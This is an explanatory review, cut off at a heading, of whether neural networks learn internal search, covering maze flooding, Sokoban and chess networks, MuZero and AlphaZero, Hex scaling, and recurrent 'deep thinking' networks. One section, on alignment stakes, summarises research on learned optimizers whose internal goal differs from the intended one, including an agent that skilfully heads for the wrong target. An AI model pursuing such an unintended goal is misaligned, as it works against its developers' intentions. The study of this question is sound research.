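# Gains from extra computation and success on harder problems as evidence that a neural network has learned to search

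## Why longer thinking and harder problems are taken as signs of search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function gives good outputs on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, and it is not obvious from the weights. A network that solves mazes or plays a puzzle game well may therefore be using any of several quite different methods. One possibility of particular interest is that the network searches, meaning that it produces several candidate plans or solutions, evaluates them and chooses among them.

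Much of the evidence that neural networks learn to search comes from their behaviour, which is far easier to measure than their internal mechanisms. Some networks do better when they get more computation, with their weights unchanged, and some solve problems larger or harder than any in their training data. A program that searches would do both. How strongly either ability suggests search depends on what else could produce it.

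### Three ways to solve a maze

A network that is given a picture of a maze and has to find the way from the start to the exit could use lookup, a fixed, learned mapping from input to output. The simplest kind of lookup is a stored table of mazes and answers. A subtler kind is pattern matching, which relies on regularities such as how corridors that are usually dead ends look. Neither kind includes a process that could run for longer.

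An iterative algorithm repeats the same step until it reaches the answer. Flooding, the simplest case, marks the start square of a maze as wet, then at every step wets each open square that touches a wet one. Ringel and de Bem (2018), in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*, showed how a network can do this. The network had to determine whether any path joins the start to the centre of the maze. Each layer takes the maze and the current image of wet squares, and with the right weights it marks an open square as wet if that square or one of its four neighbours is already wet. After d layers, such a network labels every unsolvable maze correctly, but a solvable one only if its shortest path has length d or less.

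Training the same architecture on the same task did not always produce this solution. On mazes 16 squares wide, three of seven runs that began from positive weights learned a variant of flooding, an iterative algorithm, with about 9% error. When the initial weights could also be negative, error never fell below 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. In those runs the network had learned a poor lookup based on a correlation between walls near the centre and unsolvable mazes, and it ignored the starting point.

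Search differs from both because it evaluates alternatives. A maze solver that searches might follow one corridor, judge it hopeless and go back to try another, or it might lay out several routes and keep the shortest. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition close to the one here. That definition requires a process that generates multiple plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans may be partial. Computer scientists call flooding "breadth-first search", as do Ringel and de Bem, but under this narrower definition it is an iterative algorithm because it never scores one route against another.

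### Depth, recurrence and the receptive field

A feed-forward network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images and grids, each unit reads only a small patch of the layer below, typically three squares by three. The receptive field of an output is the part of the input that can influence it. With three-by-three patches, it grows by one square in every direction with each layer. A network of L layers that passes information along a path one square at a time cannot trace a path much longer than L squares.

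Networks reach that limit quickly as mazes grow. Ringel and de Bem note that in the worst case the only path winds through a large share of all the squares, so the depth has to grow with the area of the maze, not its width. *ASNets* (2019) describes the same problem in networks that choose actions for planning problems. No network of this kind with a fixed depth can cover a class of problems that need arbitrarily long chains of steps, so the paper adds hints computed by a conventional planner to the network's input.

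A recurrent network avoids the limit by applying the same block of layers, with the same weights, over several iterations. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, measure the effective depth of such networks as p + nq, where p is the number of ordinary layers, q the number of layers in the repeated block and n the number of iterations. For example, a network with four ordinary layers and a one-layer block applied three times has an effective depth of seven. A user can increase a recurrent network's effective depth after training by raising n, which adds no weights, whereas a feed-forward network's depth is fixed before training.

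A wider view doesn't explain the whole benefit of depth. Eight 3 by 3 convolutions already connect every square of a 9 by 9 maze to every other, and twelve do the same for a 13 by 13 maze. Yet Schwarzschild, Gupta and their co-authors found that accuracy generally kept rising as they went from 8 to 44 layers. A network that receives information from the whole maze still has to work out the path. Some networks, including the Sokoban agent introduced below, are also exempt from the limit of one square per layer, because they have shortcuts that carry a summary of the whole board to every square at once.

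The argument has a more general version in complexity theory. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable width and shallow depth can solve it, so that extra processors cannot replace extra steps. Earlier proofs show that standard networks of fixed depth, polynomial width and limited precision can compute only what constant-depth circuits can. If inherently serial problems exist, as most complexity theorists believe, those networks cannot solve them in general, but networks with repeated layers may be able to. This is a worst-case result, so a shallow network may still solve most instances that come up in practice.

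A problem can require many steps without requiring any choice among plans, so the need for many steps does not by itself indicate search. One of Liu and colleagues' central examples is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a row of cells updates repeatedly by eight simple rules. As far as anyone knows, predicting a distant row requires working through the rows before it, but that calculation does not involve comparing candidates.

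### The two tests as one function

Both abilities can be described with one function, A(m, n), the accuracy of a trained network on instances of size n when it runs for m iterations. For a game agent, m is the number of thinking steps, in which the agent sees the same position again and its actions have no effect. For a language model, m is the number of tokens. Suppose training used m₀ iterations and instances no larger than n₀. The extra-computation gain at size n is A(m, n) − A(m₀, n) for some m above m₀, with the weights frozen. Extrapolation is high accuracy at some n above n₀.

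Tests are informative when they use both more iterations and harder problems than training did. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks that could handle longer bit strings, larger mazes and harder chess puzzles than those in training. On bit strings and mazes of the training size, the networks were already almost perfect, so extra iterations had little room to help and slightly reduced accuracy. On larger instances, the networks extrapolated little until they were given more iterations, because the number used in training left them too few steps to finish.

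They read success in this region as a sign that a network had learned a scalable method instead of memorizing a mapping. That reading is fair, but scalable methods include iterative algorithms as well as search. A pure lookup's accuracy stays flat as m increases. Flooding's accuracy rises, because on solvable mazes A(m, n) is the share of mazes of size n whose shortest path has length m or less.

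Now take a searcher that tries one random candidate per iteration, has a chance p of hitting the right one each time, and recognizes it when it does. Its accuracy is

A(m, n) = 1 − (1 − p)^m,

where p shrinks as n grows. If the path lengths in a set of mazes happen to follow a geometric distribution with the same p, flooding produces this very curve, point for point. The coincidence is more general than the example. Any curve that rises with m could come from an iterative algorithm whose instances need different numbers of steps. The shape of A(m, n) can count against lookup, but taken alone it cannot tell search from iteration.

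### What counting rules out

The case against lookup is strong against one kind of lookup and weak against another, as Sokoban shows. In this game, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push may make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on levels with four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

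Leave out the inner walls and count the arrangements. Four boxes fit on 64 squares in 635,376 ways. So do four targets, since a box may stand on a target. The agent can occupy any of the 60 squares without a box. The product,

635,376 × 635,376 × 60 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³,

compares with 900,000 training levels, or about 27 million arrangements for every level. Some of these arrangements are unsolvable, but inner walls multiply the total many times over. Nor does it help much that the agent passes through many positions in each level. Had every one of a billion training steps shown it a new arrangement, there would still be some 24,000 arrangements for each one seen. The main test set also shares no level with the training set. Literal recall is hopeless as an explanation of success on new levels.

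The argument does not rule out learned pattern matching, as a chess result shows. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-layer network on about 15 billion estimates of a move's winning chances, made by Stockfish, a very strong chess program that does search. During play, the network rates each legal move separately and a simple rule picks the best. No code outside the network looks further ahead. The system reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

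So a network with a fixed number of layers, and no way to run for longer, can generalize very well across a set of positions far too large to store. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's evaluation into the network. Its 16 layers may still carry out some short look-ahead, but playing strength does not show whether they do. Good play on new positions is therefore weak evidence for search.

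### Three behavioural marks of planning

Guez and colleagues were aware that their agent's inner workings were unknown, but chose to judge it by its behaviour. The agent was "model-free", meaning that it learned from reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure or model of how the game works. Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, which would rule out such an agent from the start. Guez and colleagues questioned these definitions by imagining a deep network that had learned from examples to imitate a planning process almost perfectly, and asking whether a definition of planning should exclude it. They preferred to test for foresight, the effect of planning, and leave the mechanism open.

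They proposed three marks:

- **Generalization.** A simple learned function should struggle across a combinatorial space of situations, whereas a planner can work out an answer for the case at hand.
- **Data efficiency.** The rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position, so an agent that plans should need fewer examples.
- **Use of thinking time.** The longer a planner computes before it acts, the better it should do.

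Their agent showed all three signs, including a higher success rate when it got extra steps before its first move. A planner would be expected to show each of them, but so can a system that doesn't plan. The chess network generalizes with a fixed mapping, and flooding makes good use of extra time. Data efficiency may owe much to architecture, since a convolutional network applies one learned rule at every square instead of learning it separately for each.

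Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also object that other mechanisms might produce planning-like behaviour in these games. They ask instead whether an agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and whether those plans influence its actions. Answering this requires examining the agent's internal computations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, have since reverse-engineered part of an agent of the same design.

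The thought experiment is persuasive if the aim is to predict what an agent can do, but much less so if the aim is to learn how the agent does it. Interest in learned search comes largely from people with the second aim.

### Why training might favour search

The best-known expression of that interest is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well, using a scoring rule explicitly represented inside the system. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer optimized it to do so, but the cap itself is not an optimizer.

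The definition is broader than the narrow sense of search. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, including gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to reduce error. The online essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* likewise treats gradient descent as a central example of search, and a thermostat as a central counter-example. Under the narrow sense, gradient descent is an iterative algorithm rather than a search, because it improves a single candidate and never chooses among several. Similarly, a network that starts with a rough plan and keeps repairing it may be an optimizer under the broad definition without searching in the narrow sense.

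Why would training produce an optimizer at all? Hubinger and colleagues argue that search generalizes, and they sketch a toy model. An environment has N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total budget of P bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the space of remaining policies. It can spend the budget on tuning responses in advance, which it must spread over all N instances, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of optimization itself, afresh, on whichever instance it meets. Each instance then receives

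(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so the network's own search is worth improving until one more bit of search requires N bits of training.

As an illustration, suppose that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With 10 instances, the best choice is x = 5, which raises the total per instance only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 1,000 instances, tuning alone gives 10 bits each, while putting the whole budget into search gives 100. A more varied environment therefore favors search more strongly. A second argument is that a list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training process biased toward simple solutions may find the procedure.

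Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable assumptions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the description-length argument and holds that realistic training is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe. Chess is also a less clear-cut case than it seemed in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network trained by reward would plausibly need something like an internal tree search to play well. Ruoss and colleagues' network doesn't directly refute this, because it learned from a program that searches rather than from reward, but it does show how well a fixed stack of layers can play.

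The inference also has a gap. The argument is that search leads to generalization. To conclude that a network searches because it generalizes, we must also assume that no other procedure generalizes as well. Flooding is a counterexample, since it is a short procedure that solves every maze.

### What is at stake for alignment

For AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, the worry is that a network that searches must have a goal to search for, and this goal may differ from the intended one because training doesn't specify it explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skilfully head for the red objects, using the abilities it learned in training to pursue the wrong goal. A table of stored answers would more likely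 fail to reach anything in the new maze.

Finding a search process inside a network might therefore reveal the goal that drives it. The essay *searching for searching for search* describes this hope and a bolder one, that engineers could replace the goal without losing the network's abilities. The essay expresses doubt that the programme is worth pursuing, partly because no definition of search is widely accepted. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* points out that the optimizer definition covers only systems that select among options and omits those that steer, as a thermostat does.

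Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, though they note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The red-door example gives some reason to doubt that it is necessary. An agent could use a flood fill, which spreads outward through the maze from the agent's position until it reaches something red, and then walk there. It would take the shortest route to the wrong object without comparing any plans.

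## Programs that are known to search

Some game programs certainly search, because their developers wrote the search by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero combine a trained network with separate code that tries out sequences of moves, evaluates them and picks one. This counts as search even under the narrow definition. These programs therefore show how extra computation and unfamiliar problems affect a system known to search.

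### Monte Carlo tree search

Both programs run Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one position at a time. The root of the tree is the current position and each branch is a move. For any position, the network supplies a policy, which gives every move a probability, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts at the root. The program follows moves down the tree, preferring those with a high average value so far, a high policy probability and few earlier visits (selection). When it reaches a move it has not tried, it adds the resulting position to the tree (expansion). The network then estimates the value of that position. In the classic version, which *Minibal* (2026) summarizes, the program instead plays random moves from there and uses the outcome. Finally, the program updates the average value of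 every move on the path (backup). After a fixed number of simulations, it generally plays the move it has visited most.

The selection rule balances promising moves against neglected ones. In the version that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give for MuZero, the program takes the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N),

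where Q is the move's average value, P its policy probability, N its number of visits and T the total visits to all moves from that position. The factor c stays close to 1.25 in searches of a few hundred simulations. Suppose one move has Q = 0.6, P = 0.8 and 90 visits, and its only rival has Q = 0.5, P = 0.2 and 10 visits. The scores are about 0.71 and 0.73, so the next simulation explores the rival, although it looks worse so far.

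With a single simulation, the program plays the move that the network's policy ranks highest. Any improvement from running more simulations comes from the search, since the weights do not change.

### Strength and thinking time

Strength in these games is usually measured in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) plots AlphaZero's rating in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, against its thinking time per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo, the champion programs it played, which use a different kind of search. Silver and colleagues caution that frequent draws compress the scale in chess.

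The team's 2018 article, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gives a clearer measure. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo with equal time, and 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time. If draws count as losses, the hundredfold increase in time added about 430 Elo points, or 65 per doubling. The article also follows a single chess search from 100 simulations to a million, during which the program considered one pawn move but finally played another.

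MuZero has to learn how its games work. Its network turns the current position into a hidden state and predicts how each move would change that state, and its tree search uses these predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it to play Go with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds. When they allowed up to 10 seconds per move, its strength kept rising and matched that of AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules.

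By contrast, the same algorithm's average score on 57 Atari video games rose slightly as the number of simulations per search increased to about 100, then levelled off and slipped a little. Training had used 50 simulations per search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. They also found that the network played well with a single simulation, and suggest that its policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

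MuZero's policy learns to imitate the output of its own search, so a move that once took 50 simulations to find may later be the network's first choice. The gain from extra computation therefore measures only what search adds to a network that has probably already absorbed many of the search's results.

Recent measurements still show large gains from extra search in board games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested three versions of a network from late in training, when further training had almost stopped helping. Their ratings were 2,331 to 2,347 points with 64 searches per move and 2,658 to 2,714 with 400. That is roughly 120 to 145 points per doubling of searches, though the two sets of matches used opponents of different strength and each rating rests on only 100 games.

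In another 2026 experiment, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* attached the same off-the-shelf tree search to networks from two training methods. Networks trained with the paper's own method, KLENT, also became stronger as the number of simulations increased. Such a steep rise can therefore come from a search procedure added after training, and may not tell us anything about the network's own computation.

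### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training is worth in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Their networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training. To rate the snapshots, Jones had pairs of them play 1,024 games each, about 700 million games in total. Jones set the zero point of the rating scale at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

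Every agent had trained with a search of 64 positions, or nodes, per move. Jones then took a selection of snapshots from the 9 by 9 board and varied the search at play time from 1 node to 512. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Across snapshots, ten times more training computation could replace about fifteen times as much computation at play time, down to the minimum of one node. Agents of equal strength therefore lie roughly on the curve

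(training computation)^1.18 × (play-time computation) = constant,

because 10^1.18 is about 15. If an agent needs 150 nodes per move to reach a certain rating, a network of the same size trained ten times longer should need only about 10.

Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised at how easily computation in one could replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation, which resembles Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, is that search during play has to find a good answer for only one position, while training must improve the answers for all of them.

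The exchange rate between training and play-time computation varies with the strength of the agent. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiments. For weak agents, reducing training computation by a factor of 10 required about 40 times more computation at play time. For strong agents, about 13 times more computation at play time could reduce training computation by a factor of 40. At perfect play, the trade-off disappeared.

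The same search code, on the same game, may add hundreds of points or almost none, depending on where an agent is on the S-curve. An agent that already plays almost perfectly has little left to gain. Jones's results do not test extrapolation, however, because every agent played on the board size it had trained on. Jones's formula for the computation needed for training did carry over from small boards to large ones, but this does not show that any one network's skill would.

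### Small and negative gains in MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines what search contributes to MuZero. The researchers trained MuZero on eight tasks: two board or puzzle games, three maze or video games, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. In one comparison, they switched off the search after training and let the policy act alone. In another, which covered every task except Go, they varied the number of simulations used in the search, up to 625, compared with 10 to 50 during training.

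| Task | Score without search at play | Score with search at play | Correlation of score with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 203 | 620 | 0.77 |
| Cheetah (running) | 840 | 886 | 0.25, not significant |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 692 | 788 | 0.32, not significant |
| Hero (video game) | 29,970 | 29,917 | −0.12, not significant |
| Ms. Pacman (video game) | 41,960 | 45,347 | −0.23, not significant |
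| Minipacman (small maze game) | 300 | 310 | −0.39 |
| Sokoban (share of levels solved) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Go on a 9 by 9 board (share of games won) | 0.40 | 0.72 | not measured |

The scores are medians over several training runs. On a scale from an untrained agent to full MuZero, the median agent kept 90.3% of its performance without any search at play time. Only Acrobot and Go depended heavily on that search, and it made no difference in Hero. Running more simulations than in training improved performance in Acrobot and Sokoban, reduced it in Minipacman and had no clear effect in the other four tasks. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal budget.

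Search mattered more during training, but even then it seldom had to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search trees limited to one, two, three or five steps, or with no limit, and then tested the policies without search. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved the policies further in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but made them worse in Minipacman.

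An inaccurate learned model might explain the weak gains at play time, so Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with the real simulator. Scores then rose with the budget in six of the seven tasks, but the median gain over the normal score was still only about two percentage points, whether they used 25, 125 or 625 simulations. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator for that game also reveals information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

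The remaining errors are in the network's value estimates. To expose them, Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a breadth-first version that ignores the policy, tries every move in turn and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five available actions once, and choosing among them this way was much worse than not searching at all. Their explanation is that the value estimates are least reliable for moves the policy rarely makes, because the positions those moves lead to seldom appear in the network's training data.

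*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a similar dependence in Cart Pole, a simple balancing task. Without guidance from the policy, search with the learned model did far worse than search with the true one, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap.

### Unfamiliar mazes and an unfamiliar opponent

Search was not enough to make MuZero generalize well to new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones, some of the same type and some of a different type. When the agents searched with their learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator gave somewhat larger gains, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. They began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

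*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, which uses Monte Carlo tree search and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it lures KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, it lost 95.7%. Another version of about equal strength still lost 72% with 10 million positions per move.

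Wang and colleagues found that search helped KataGo, but only with an enormous amount of computation, and that it did not correct the underlying mistake. This result qualifies the MuZero curve for Go, where going from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move brings a large gain against ordinary opponents, because the network evaluates those games well. Against a strategy that the network misjudges, even a very large search may not look far enough ahead to discover the error.

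### How a searcher's curve can be flat

A small change to the random searcher from the previous section, which has a chance p of success at each try, reproduces much of this pattern. Suppose that it now mistakes a wrong candidate for a right one with probability ε, and that it stops at the first candidate it accepts. Its accuracy after m iterations is then

A(m) = p / (p + (1 − p)ε) × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − ε))^m].

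When ε = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula, and accuracy approaches 100%. When p and ε are both 1%, accuracy never exceeds about 50%, however long the search runs. On harder problems, where p is 0.1% and ε is still 1%, the limit drops to 9%. A searcher with slightly unreliable evaluations can therefore stop benefiting from extra time and extrapolate badly. If training has raised p close to 1, the first candidate is nearly always right, so more iterations add almost nothing.

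Accuracy can fall if a program keeps searching and picks the candidate with the highest estimate, because every new candidate is another chance to overrate a bad one. Game theorists have known since the 1980s of a related effect, in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews artificial games that show this effect. It is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ widely in value, and the evaluation distinguishes only a few levels. It is uncommon in real games, though it occurs in some chess positions.

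MuZero runs the same kind of search in the Atari game Hero as in Go, but it scores no higher in Hero with the search than without it. The lack of a gain therefore does not rule out search, either in a program like MuZero or in a network that may have learned to search on its own.

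## Recurrent networks on bit strings, mazes and chess puzzles

AlphaZero and MuZero search because their developers wrote code that does it. A "deep thinking" network has no such code. It is a recurrent network that learns only from problems and their solutions, and its developers never specify what any single step should do. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write it as

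f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x))).

Here x is the problem, such as a picture of a maze. A convolutional layer, p, turns it into features, a stack of internal images with the same height and width as the input. The block r, made of four convolutional layers, turns these features into new ones, and r^m means the network applies this block m times with the same weights. Three final layers, h, turn the last features into an answer. The effective depth is therefore 4 + 4m layers.

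The value of m is fixed during training but can be raised afterwards. The network also accepts inputs of any size, because a convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole input.

### Three tasks with easy and hard versions

Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced these networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* They trained the networks on easy problems involving bit strings, mazes and chess puzzles, then tested them on harder ones.

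The simplest task is to compute running parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and each output bit records whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1011, the output is 1101. Flipping one input bit flips every output bit from that position on, so the last output bit depends on the whole string. The networks were trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits.

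The maze training set held 50,000 examples of 9 by 9 squares, and the test set held 10,000 of 13 by 13. The network marks every pixel as on or off the path, and a single wrong pixel counts as a failure. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program generates these mazes. The corridors never form a loop, so exactly one path joins the start to the exit. The networks therefore never have to find the shorter of two routes, and some fail on mazes with loops.

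The chess puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Each is a mid-game position with one best move, and the network must mark the squares the piece moves from and to. When someone attempts a puzzle, Lichess updates the player's rating and the puzzle's rating as if the two had played a game. The training set consisted of 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385, and the test set of 100,000 rated above that.

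### What the extra iterations added

Recurrent networks did only slightly better than feed-forward networks when they ran for no more iterations than in training. Those trained with 9, 10 and 11 iterations solved 25%, 31% and 35% of the 40-bit strings, while feed-forward networks of the same depths solved 22% to 25%. The recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings when given more iterations.

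Making the feed-forward networks deeper did not close the gap. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. All of them learned the 32-bit strings well, but the best results on longer strings were 53% at 40 bits and 27% at 44 bits, and neither came from the deepest network.

Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more iterations raised that to over 70%. More iterations also helped in chess, but only modestly.

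Easier problems also needed fewer iterations. Networks that had learned to solve 44-bit strings in ten iterations solved every 16-bit test string after four. A fixed mapping that needed exactly ten applications of the block would not give correct answers after four.

A recurrent network can give an answer after every iteration, and the evaluation used the one in which the network was most confident. A network that finds the right answer at iteration 20 and changes it to a wrong one at iteration 25 may still be marked correct, so the accuracy curve can hide such losses. The scoring rule is also a very small search, because it collects several candidate answers, scores them and picks one. The evaluation code performs this search, so it is not evidence that the network has learned to search.

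Schwarzschild and colleagues accept a separate problem with the chess result, which is that a puzzle's rating may be a weak stand-in for the computation it requires. A longer string or a bigger maze needs more steps from any method that works through it piece by piece. But every chessboard has 64 squares, and a puzzle's rating measures how often people fail to solve it. People may overlook a short combination because the move looks unnatural. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using problems of a fixed size for which a standard algorithm gives the number of rounds needed. It keeps these apart from problems that are merely larger, where success depends on whether the learned step works at any size. Without such a count, the small gains in chess may mean that the network learned nothing that benefits from more time, or that the harder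 puzzles don't need more time.

### The receptive-field control

Extra iterations also widen the receptive field, so a network might improve simply because each output can depend on more of the input. In the bit-string networks, the receptive field grows by one bit on each side per layer, so the last output for a 40-bit string can depend on the first bit only after 39 layers.

To test this explanation, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared recurrent networks running for 16 iterations with feed-forward networks of 68 layers. The two have the same effective depth and receptive field, but only the recurrent networks did well on the longer strings. Before any extra iterations, even the shallowest recurrent network had 40 layers, enough to see the whole of a 40-bit string, but it solved only a quarter of the strings of that length.

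The maze experiments used dilated filters, which leave gaps between the pixels they sample and so cover a wider area without extra layers or weights. At 36 layers, these filters raised accuracy on the larger mazes from 23% to 51% for recurrent networks and from 18% to 27% for feed-forward networks. A wider view clearly helps, and by more than the "slight improvements" the paper mentions, but the advantage of recurrent networks over feed-forward ones also grew, from about 5 percentage points to 24.

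The control shows that a wider view alone does not explain the gain. The feed-forward networks lacked a step that they could repeat. This is good evidence that the recurrent networks learned a reusable step, but it is not evidence either way on whether that step compares candidates.

### Overthinking and two remedies

The improvement in these first networks did not last. In one maze illustrated by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output was correct for two iterations and then a few pixels flipped. Bansal and colleagues found that this problem, which they call overthinking, becomes severe when such networks run for many more iterations than in training. On 48-bit strings and 13 by 13 mazes, accuracy rose with the number of iterations and then collapsed. In chess, it fell substantially after about 70 iterations.

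They explain this from the formula, in which the network receives the problem x only once, through p. After that, the features have to carry both the problem and the partial answer, and the block slightly distorts them at each iteration. Suppose, for illustration, that each iteration corrupts each stored bit with a probability of one in 10,000. Over 30 iterations on a 32-bit string, the expected number of corrupted bits is about 0.1, too few for training to correct reliably. Over 500 iterations on a 512-bit string, it is about 26.

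The first remedy is to feed the input back in at every iteration, which Bansal and colleagues call "recall". If φ stands for the features, the update changes from φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁) to

φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x]),

where the brackets mean that the network stacks the original input on top of the features. An additional layer merges the two, so each iteration now has five layers. The network can no longer lose the problem, whatever happens to its features.

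The other remedy, the progressive loss, changes the training. A loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. For each batch of examples, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and a random number k between 1 and m − n.
2. Run the network for n iterations, then treat the resulting features as given. Training will not adjust the weights on account of anything that happened in these iterations.
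3. Run k more iterations, read out the answer and measure its error, L_prog.
4. Separately, run the network from the start for all m iterations and measure the error, L_max.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) · L_max + α · L_prog, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

With m = 30, one draw might be n = 12 and k = 7. The block then has seven iterations to improve the result of the first twelve, including any mistakes. The next draw might be n = 3 and k = 20. A block that relied on behaving differently at iteration 5 would do badly, because it is not given the iteration number during training. The best value of α was 1 for strings, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

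Bansal and colleagues tested each remedy alone and both together. They trained every network with at most 30 iterations, on 32-bit strings, 9 by 9 mazes or the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. The chess column shows accuracy on the next 100,000 puzzles in order of difficulty, and every figure in the table is the best accuracy at any number of iterations.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 by 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
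|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, no remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Re-feeding only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Re-feeding the input made the large jumps to harder problems possible. On strings, the progressive loss added little accuracy but roughly halved the number of iterations needed to reach peak accuracy, from 466 to 237. On mazes, the loss made good but erratic results reliable.

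The networks with both remedies also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201 squares. Of the 26 failures, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues used 2,000 iterations for a maze of this size, which amounts to 10,004 layers.

Chess again looks different, because either remedy alone brought nearly all of the four-point improvement. Using both mainly kept accuracy steady over many iterations. On still harder puzzles, Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling that neither remedy removed.

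These averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their own training problems. That excluded one in five of the maze networks with re-feeding and about half of the chess networks. This is reasonable for measuring what a successfully trained network can do, but it makes success look more common than it was.

### How well the remedies hold up

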